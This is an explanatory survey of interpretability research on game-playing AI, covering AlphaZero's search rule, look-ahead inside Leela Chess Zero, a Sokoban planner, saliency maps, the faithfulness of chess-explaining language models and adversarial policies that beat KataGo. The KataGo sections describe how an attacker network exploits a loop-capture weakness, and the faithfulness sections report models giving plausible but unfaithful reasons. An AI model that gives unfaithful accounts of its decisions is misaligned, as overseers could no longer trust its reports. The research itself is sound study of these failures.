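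Been Kim, who co-wrote the AlphaZero study, has moved from interpreting networks to teaching people at least some of what they contain. *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an account of this approach from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, which MIT Technology Review excerpted in November 2026. According to the excerpt, the grandmasters' comments suggested that they had some explicit understanding of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was.

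Researchers could test some of this by moving one of Black's pieces in the position with the queen, so that White no longer has time to regroup, and checking whether the players still choose the retreat. A player who understood the plan should abandon it when the reason for it disappears, while one who had learned only what such positions look like would probably still play it. Researchers could also ask one grandmaster to explain the concept in words to another who hasn't seen the puzzles. If the second player then improved, it would show that people can pass on the concept without AlphaZero's examples.

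Teaching this way would be harder outside games. According to the excerpt, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

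## Search outside the network and look-ahead inside it

AlphaZero's network and tree search together produced the moves that the grandmasters studied, so an explanation of only the network or only the search can miss the reason for a move. Some game-playing networks also appear to look ahead internally, without help from the search.

### How the search chooses what to examine

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's selection rule in words. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives the formula that Leela Chess Zero uses, which follows AlphaZero's. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest score:

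score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average of all the evaluations made below the move so far. P is the move's prior, the probability the policy network gave it before any search. N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and the total counts visits to every move in the position. c sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. In practice c grows slowly during the search, but a constant of 1.5 is enough for an example.

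Suppose the search has made 100 visits, with 60 to move A, 4 to move B and the rest to other moves that score lower.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.30 | 0.55 |

The search tries B next, although the network originally rated A six times as likely. It follows the same rule down the tree, from each side's point of view in turn, until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into Q for every move on the way there.

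If B's average stayed at 0.25, the search would visit B 53 times in a row before A had the higher score again (ignoring the other moves). If instead the next two visits to B each ended in a forced loss, worth −1, B's average would fall to −0.17 and its score to 0.05, and the search would return to A.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average value. If time ran out at the moment shown in the table, it would play A, even though B looked better. Part of the explanation would be that the search stopped before B could catch up in visits.

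### What a search tree explains

The search tree often shows why AlphaZero rejected a move, because it records the replies that lowered the move's value. A player can try those replies on a board, which makes this kind of explanation easier to follow than most explanations of neural networks.

But the line usually ends in a position that the network scored. The tree may record a score of 0.4, but not why the position deserves it. Leela's search uses the network to score every position except checkmates, stalemates and other draws by rule.

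The priors also come from the network, and they affect which moves the tree includes. After 100 visits, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.015, so the search may never examine it. If it doesn't, the move is rejected only because the network gave it a low prior.

Even a value inside the tree can be hard to trace to a particular line. Suppose a move allows three replies, which would leave the player with 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4. Stockfish's kind of search assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply, so it values the move at −0.4, and that one reply explains the number. AlphaZero's search averages, so after one visit to each reply it values the move at 0.2, and no single line accounts for the result. Further visits to the strongest reply would pull the average towards −0.4, but the other two would still count a little. Silver and colleagues defend averaging because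 the network's errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas Stockfish's method can pass the largest error up to the top of the tree.

### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) removed the search from Leela Chess Zero to test whether its policy network looks ahead by itself. The network processes each position only once, yet its Lichess rating is above 2600. It is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one. It learned by supervised training on searches guided by an earlier network, so any look-ahead it has didn't have to come from self-play.

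Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

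They first used activation patching. For each puzzle they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed the strong network's choice but barely affected the weak one. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

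The information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry it. Of this head's 4,096 possible connections between squares, Jenner and colleagues switched off only the connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Switching off the other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

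Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. If the third move is a rook move, blocking the information that "rook heads" carry from the rook's landing square should prevent the network from computing what the rook would do there. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the right kind of piece lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

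Finally, a probe trained on the network's activations predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The high score depends partly on the choice of puzzles, since the network solves all of them and each has a single best line. The patching and ablation results matter more because they show that the network uses this information.

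These experiments establish that look-ahead exists in this network, but not how often it matters. The puzzles were unusually tactical, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line in each position, so they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

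In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split between two good first moves. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to start the other line, as we would expect if the network compared the two lines.

Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh is the player's fourth turn, and probes predicted its landing square only slightly better than probes on an untrained network did. The same head in layer 12 helped carry information about these later moves, but it was important mainly when the opponent recaptured on the square the player had just moved to. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply landed elsewhere, patching any single head had little effect.

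A search has to consider the opponent's replies, and probes could read those replies from the network's activations. But patching the replies' landing squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these positions. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't show whether the network plans or has learned very sophisticated pattern matching.

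### Solutions that disappear before the output

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tested whether the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied plays a checkmate once it has worked one out. It did this by reading off the move the network would choose at each layer.

The method is a version of the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer into the part of the network that normally produces the output. This version sets the contributions of all later layers to zero but keeps the rescaling steps between them, because this network rescales its activations after every layer. This produces a full set of move probabilities for each layer, and each of these policies can play chess.

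In a tournament between the policies from different layers, the first layer's policy had a rating of 609. Ratings rose to about 1,000 by the sixth layer, hardly changed over the next five, and then climbed steeply to 2,268 for the full network. The top-ranked move changed between layers, rather than one move steadily gaining probability. In one puzzle, the top-ranked moves were greedy captures in the early layers, checks in a middle layer, a quiet rook move in a later one, and the winning knight sacrifice only in the final output.

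In many other puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output didn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave every later move of the solution a probability above 50%, given the moves before it. The solution ended in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and in about half of those the player needed just two moves.

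The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that the middle layers' correct moves were not all luck. Some would be accidental, since there are fifteen readings before the final one. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%, and switching off the single connection in layer 12 cut that to 1.0%. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution was still the top choice after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step could have removed it.

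The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers therefore suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To measure this, they compared the layers' preferences for Stockfish 8's concepts, such as king safety. For example, if a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and late layers increasingly favoured safety.

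They then changed the preference directly. Using positions from ordinary play, they found the direction in the activations that most increased the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way near the end of the network. This steering recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering along random directions helped far less.

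This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that steering works only by uncovering a hidden solution. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles usually reward attacking moves, so a less cautious network would probably solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. The researchers also don't know how the network implements the preference for safety.

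The network learned to match search results rather than to solve puzzles, so the researchers tested whether this training target was at fault by running the original training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so the target would have been right if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. A preference for safety that usually helps seems to have carried over to rare positions where it doesn't.

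Adding the search back corrects many of these errors. A low prior gives the winning move a small bonus in the selection rule, so the search needs more visits to estimate the move's value accurately. With enough visits, the engine found the forgotten solutions, though it would have needed fewer with priors from the second-to-last layer. The final layer made the search more efficient on puzzles that the network already solved, so removing it would make the search less efficient on those puzzles.

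Someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism, and confirmed by patching that it worked, would still have mispredicted the network's move in all 8,648 positions. Finding an algorithm inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do, because other parts can outweigh it. A network that plays the wrong move may also have found the right one. The researchers cite similar late reversals in language models, so there is no reason to blame self-play for the problem.

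### Chess features and a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to break BT4, a newer Leela network, into readable parts without choosing the concepts first. They used transcoders for the feed-forward layers and a comparable tool for the attention layers. The attention tool describes the information moving between squares using only a few active features at a time.

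Three chess players rated samples of these features from 1 to 5 according to how consistent the activating squares were. They also rated the network's own neurons.

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The transcoder features were much more consistent than the neurons, but no simpler. However, there were only three raters, and one had a playing rating of just over 1000 and may have missed patterns a stronger player would recognise. Single neurons are also hard to read in ordinary supervised networks, so their low score here isn't a sign of self-play.

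Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for some features and checked them automatically. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. For a feature labelled as checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, the rule held in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule. Several narrower features may together cover these threats, or the label may be too broad.

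The researchers fitted both tools to about 12.5 million positions from human Lichess games. Like the AlphaZero probes, the tools may therefore miss ideas that rarely matter in human play.

With these features, Lin and colleagues traced how the network handled a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

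The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend that square. The network used both facts. Three attention features carried information from the bishop's square to h7, and cutting those connections lowered the probability of checkmate to 23.4%. Another feature marked the squares that the rook defended. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, lowered the probability to 9.3%.

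It was harder to guess why the network had not given the winning move a higher probability. White's pawn on g2 has no part in the checkmate, and a person looking at the board would probably never have suspected it, but removing it raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and switching off the feature that detected it raised the probability almost as much, to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to too much weight on defence. They argue that the pawn made the network treat the queen as protected and g2 as the square under threat, which made it less likely to move the queen or leave the f6 pawn where it was. Their tests support this only weakly. Changing the feature related to the queen's protection raised the probability of checkmate by 3.6 percentage points, and copying the threat from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. By comparison,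 switching off the pawn feature had raised the probability of checkmate by about 62 points. The evidence that the pawn feature matters is strong, but most of the route from the pawn to the missed checkmate remains unexplained.

The mistake resembles the forgotten puzzles because defense seems to have outweighed a win. But it is one position in a different network, so it illustrates the pattern without confirming it.

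### Reading a ladder in Go

Leela Zero, the Go program, is a separate project from Leela Chess Zero, and its network did learn from self-play, like AlphaGo Zero's. Ladders, which are long chases in Go, are a good test of looking ahead. The attacker normally wins, but the defender escapes if it has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the path of the chase. A player has to notice that stone before starting, perhaps ten or more moves ahead.

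In a test with 50 pairs of boards, the network typically gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network has 40 layers of 256 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations the size of the board. Using activation patching to copy one channel in the first five layers from a board with a breaker to one without produced 79.9% of the change. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

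The information also arrives about as early as it can. Each layer of this network passes information at most two points across the board, so in one example a breaker needed at least four layers to affect the ladder move. By then, the channel looked very different on the two boards.

This channel seems to record whether a stone lies in a certain area, rather than whether there is a ladder, and other parts of the network determine whether the stone's position matters. Moving one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder left the channel almost unchanged, but completely changed the network's move probabilities. How the channel forms is also less clear-cut than its effect, as a set of 154 earlier components recovered only about 40% of its influence.

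The network may therefore judge a ladder without playing it out internally, since a stone on the relevant diagonal is enough to give the answer. The network was also much worse at judging ladders that started shorter or longer than those in the test, which suggests a learned shortcut more than a general procedure. The search can still play out the ladder move by move, so the complete program may handle ladders that the network misjudges.

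### A planner with no opponent

The most detailed explanation of planning inside a network comes from one trained without an opponent, on the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without examples of correct moves or an external search program.

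The network's plan is visible in its activations. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. Some channels are active on squares where a box will go right, and others represent the other directions or the player's moves. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, the "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and the "right" channel on the next two.

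Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the channels for boxes made the player take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using probes from earlier work. The gap was wider for the player's own movements, at 53.2% against 20.7%, because the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

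The researchers could also read from the weights how the network builds a plan. Suppose a box stands several squares to the left of its target. The network first activates the "right" channel beside the box and beside the target. At each step, small sets of weights extend the path by a square or so, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values. The same weights carry these values back along the path, where they erase it and make room for another route. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network tends to choose the shorter route because that route connects first, not because any activation stores its length.

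Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and they reasoned that its plans might fade out over longer distances. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained separately.

Nobody has explained Leela's look-ahead as completely as this Sokoban network's. The opponent may be one reason, since a chess plan has to work against the best reply, while a Sokoban box stays where the player leaves it. But Sokoban also has far fewer kinds of object than chess, and this network applies the same small sets of weights to every square, which makes the weights easier to interpret. Training the same architecture on a two-player version of Sokoban, with a rival pushing boxes on the same board, would help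 to separate the effect of an opponent from the effect of a simpler game.

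## Explaining a single move and testing the explanation

Researchers had to study activations and weights in detail to explain how the Sokoban network plans. Someone using a chess or Go program usually only wants to know why it made its last move. The program can highlight the pieces that mattered or explain the move in words. Both kinds of explanation can be convincing but wrong, so the main difficulty is testing them.

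### Removing a piece to see what changes

A perturbation saliency map shows how the output changes when part of the input does. Sam Greydanus and colleagues applied this idea to Atari-playing agents in 2018, by blurring the screen around one pixel at a time. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give the two formulas as

policy saliency = ½ |π(s) − π(s′)|²
value saliency = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

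where s is the original state, s′ is the altered one, π is the list of move probabilities and V is the predicted result. In chess, removing a piece takes the place of blurring.

Both formulas can highlight pieces that have little to do with the move. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. A white knight protects the bishop, so the knight belongs in the explanation. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so the value formula marks it as important.

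Their own method, SARFA, uses Q(s, a), the expected result of each move a. It first turns these values into shares:

P(s, a) = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q over all moves)

For the chosen move, Δp is the drop in its share when a piece disappears. A second quantity, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of the other moves, compared only with each other, after and before the removal. The saliency of the piece is then

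K = 1 / (1 + D)
saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp is zero for pieces that help every move equally, and K reduces the score of pieces that mainly affect the alternatives. If the chosen move has a value of 2 and two alternatives each have a value of 0, the chosen move's share is 0.79.

| Piece removed | New values (chosen move first) | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −3, −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
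| Knight | 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Enemy pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

If V is the value of the best move, the value formula gives the queen 4.5 and the knight only 2. SARFA corrects this, but it scores the pawn almost as high as the knight, even though removing the pawn doesn't affect the chosen move and only makes an alternative better. The scores also depend on the units of Q, because multiplying every value by ten would change the shares.

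Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps and 40.8% with Greydanus's. With a third method, which uses only the drop in the chosen move's value, they solved 24.6%. (The paper's text describes this third method as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its own results.)

SARFA's maps were therefore useful to players, but this does not show that they were accurate. A map that highlights the pieces involved in the winning move is a hint, which would help even if it came from a chess coach who had never seen the program. Greydanus's maps confused players, although they may have accurately shown what affected the program's evaluation. The chess maps also explained Stockfish rather than a network trained by self-play.

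A more recent method, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025), divides an engine's predicted chance of a White win among the pieces. It starts from 0.5, the value of a board with only the two kings, and estimates how much each piece adds or subtracts. The result resembles the loan model's score. But the method explains how the engine evaluates a position rather than why it chooses a move, and a piece can be valuable without being a reason to play the bishop to b6.

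### Maps that suggest the wrong reason

A saliency map doesn't show why a region matters, so people supply their own explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a well-known claim is that agents learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall. The map did highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but its strength depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

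The other two stories were about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Changing the score reduced the agent's rewards by amounts that depended on the change, but the saliency stayed almost the same, so the map couldn't show which changes would matter. Enemies near the player also seemed more salient than distant ones, but measured saliency had almost no relationship to distance, and moving the enemies barely changed it.

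Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. This seems right, although their experiments covered only two games and one kind of agent.

More recent tests show how a map can highlight the right objects and still mislead. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. Maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would assume that the agent follows the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that the agent instead uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. To expose this, they made a version of Pong in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes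 an agent that easily beat the normal opponent but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

These agents trained against a scripted opponent, so this kind of mistake can happen without self-play. But a self-play opponent also has habits, and an agent could rely on them in the same way. A map that correctly marks the opponent as important wouldn't show whether the agent was responding to a threat or exploiting a habit.

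Asking people whether they understand an explanation is not a reliable way to test it. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to identify a Pac-Man agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. Their ratings of how well they understood the explanations did not correlate with how often they named the right goal.

Researchers could test explanation methods more strictly on a system whose workings they already know. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradient-based methods can run on it. Their versions reproduce the console's memory and screen exactly for all 64 games they tested. If a saliency method wrongly identified which part of the machine drew a pixel, anyone could verify the error. However, people designed the console, and a method that explains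 it correctly might still fail on a network that learned to play its games.

### Reasons in words

Truth, plausibility and faithfulness are different properties of a written reason. Suppose a program moves its rook and writes that the rook now controls an open file. The reason is true if the file is open and the rook controls it. It is plausible if a chess player would accept it as a reason for the move. It is faithful only if control of the file contributed to the program's choice. If the program moved the rook only to escape a threat, the reason could be true and plausible but unfaithful.

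*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents Queen, a system that writes chess moves and the reasons for them. Queen connects a Leela Chess Zero network, which processes the board position, to SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model. Sixteen added attention blocks let the language model use information from Leela's layers as it writes, with Leela's earlier layers feeding into earlier parts of the language model.

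Training began with questions that a program could answer, such as which pieces stand on a file, which captures are legal, and what the board would look like after several moves. Only the connection between the networks and the new word symbols changed at this stage. By the end, the system answered at least 96% of each type of question correctly. It then learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger language model.

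After that, Queen learned from its own analysis in seven rounds. In each round it:

1. wrote an explanation of a position, including three promising moves;
2. wrote explanations of the positions after each of those moves;
3. trained on a new explanation of the original position, which another language model had assembled from the three later ones.

Stockfish checked the moves along the way, and the researchers discarded a new explanation if its main line did not improve on the old one's. The process resembles AlphaZero's, except that its search results are text.

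Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in blitz. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2071. Each system played only 32 games, all against chess engines, so the ratings are approximate. Leela's network alone is rated 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). The 514 in that title is the rating of a version without Leela's network at the start of the seven rounds, so it should be compared with 1782, not 2697.

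A sound move from Queen is weak evidence that its explanation is also sound. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, but the whole line it gave in support did so only 68.8% of the time. In more than a fifth of the puzzles, Queen recommended a sound move but supported it with a line containing a serious mistake. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, rated Queen's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations. A model is a poor judge of its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes patterns that aren't on the board. They suspect that such errors spread from one round of training to the next.

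The closest thing to a test of faithfulness was a check on whether Queen simply copies Leela's move and generates a reason for it afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that the written reasons led to Queen's move. When Queen and Leela choose different moves, Queen's text can't explain Leela's choice.

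Researchers could test whether Queen's explanations are faithful by changing Leela's activations while Queen writes. If Queen's explanation for a move is that a bishop protects a square, blocking the information about the bishop should change both the move and the explanation. Researchers could also look for influences that a fluent explanation would probably omit. In Lin and colleagues' study, for example, an uninvolved pawn led another Leela network to miss a checkmate.

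### Removing the answer from the explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested the reasons that several general language models wrote for moves in 200 endgame puzzles. A reason specific to a move should help a reader work out what the move was, so Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move from each explanation and had another language model guess the move from the remaining text and the position.

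| Information given to the guessing model | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

These figures come from 50 of the puzzles and show how often the first guess was the move that the explanation defended. Nearly all the useful information was the move itself. GPT-4.1-mini scored much higher as the guesser, at 38–40% on the full set of puzzles, but only 6–9% when the target was the correct solution instead. The explanations were evidently better at supporting a chosen move than at identifying the correct one.

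Still, for two of the three styles of explanation, the correct move dropped out of the model's top three more often when Parfenova gave it an explanation from a different puzzle. A language model's written reasons can therefore influence its move even when they are irrelevant.

The low scores don't prove that the reasons were unfaithful. The guessing models were weak at chess and often failed to name a move, and removing the hints may also have removed part of the reasoning. A high score wouldn't prove faithfulness either, because a reason invented after the decision can still clearly indicate the chosen move. These models learned mainly from text rather than self-play, so the gap between plausible and faithful reasons is a general problem with written explanations.

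### A strategy that KataGo's users had not seen

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts what the program will do in new situations. Andrulis and colleagues say that explanations of strategic systems should provide, among other things, predictions of future states and "what-if" scenarios. A failure in KataGo, the open-source Go program, shows how hard this standard is to meet.

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another network to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

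The adversary gives up most of the board and gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, which the adversary then slowly surrounds and captures. In a typical game, KataGo had an estimated winning chance of over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the group, and KataGo could have saved it with a simple move until shortly before the end. The adversary plays at about the level of a novice against people, and human amateurs beat it easily.

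KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when using 4,096 search visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any human player. With 10 million visits, it still lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

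KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this estimate only one move before the capture. A player who asked why KataGo had left the group undefended would have concluded from the estimate that the group was safe. The search tree would have supported the same conclusion, because the search hadn't found the capture in time.

The researchers compared two boards that differed by one stone, so that only one board had a closed loop, to see where the misjudgement arises. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on looped positions. This evidence is promising but only correlational. Activation patching between the two boards would test whether those channels cause the error.

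Explanations based on ordinary games would probably not have predicted this failure. The explanation "KataGo leaves this group alone because it is safe" works well in normal play, where closed loops are rare. Probes have the same weakness if their test positions come from normal games. Tomlin and colleagues probed ELF OpenGo, a self-play network, and found that it represented Go terms about as clearly as an imitation network did. Yet ELF OpenGo lost 3.5% of its games to the adversary, which had never trained against it, and people have since beaten it with the same strategy. A network with a high probe score for "eye" or "ko" may still misjudge some groups that involve one.

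Some of these explanations may still be accurate, such as an account of why KataGo defended a corner in a normal game. But it is a mistake to extend them to positions unlike those used to check them.

### Three attempts to fix the weakness

The simplest explanation for KataGo's losses is that it had seen too few loops in training. If so, training on more of them should solve the problem. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions with loops, and the original adversary soon won almost no games.

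The success didn't last. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the updated networks. One beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and another beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Both still won by capturing loops, but with different arrangements of stones. People handle these variations equally easily, so KataGo seems to have learned something narrower than the general concept of a loop.

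Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds, which made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. The last defender could beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 visits.

The third attempt tested an explanation. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might learn a local rule for evaluating groups that fails on larger ones. If so, a different kind of network shouldn't have the problem. The researchers used self-play to train a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. Even with 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. It also misjudged loops on boards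 as small as 11 by 11. Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness, though it could still contribute to it in KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds these traps, and so may never learn to judge them. But they don't rule out deep learning in general as the cause.

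Both Go studies point out that even the best supervised image classifiers also fail on adversarial examples. The Go adversary can only make legal moves, while an attacker of a classifier can alter any pixel. But in both cases, good results on ordinary inputs don't predict how the system will behave on inputs chosen by an attacker.

A closer comparison is a Go network from a 2024 study that Tseng and colleagues cite. It combined convolution with a transformer and learned by supervised training on recorded games. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still misjudged some of the looped positions. A network can therefore fail this way without training by self-play itself. However, this one may have learned the weakness from its training games, since other Go programs had played some of them.

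### Positions with a known answer

An explanation of a move is easier to test when the best move is known for certain. In chess, this is possible for positions with seven pieces or fewer, because databases record the result of perfect play from each one. If Queen wrote that an alternative rook move in such an endgame only draws, a reader could check the claim immediately in a database.

Go is too large to solve completely, but in some late endgames the remaining areas no longer affect each other, so a program can calculate perfect play and compare KataGo's move with it. Suppose three areas are left, worth 5, 3 and 2 points to whoever plays there first, and each needs only one move. If Black starts with the largest, the players take 5, 3 and 2 in turn, and Black gains 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 points. If Black starts with the area worth 3, White takes 5 and Black takes 2, so Black gains 3 − 5 + 2 = 0.

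Varying the current score tests the reason for a move as well as the move itself. If Black is 2 points behind, only the largest area wins. If Black is 10 points ahead, all three choices win. If the program takes the largest area because it maximises its score, it should make the same choice in both cases. If it maximises only its chance of winning, all three choices are equally good when Black is 10 points ahead, so it might choose any of them. Without the exact calculation, an observer could mistake a smaller gain for a misjudgement of the board when it actually resulted from the program's goal.

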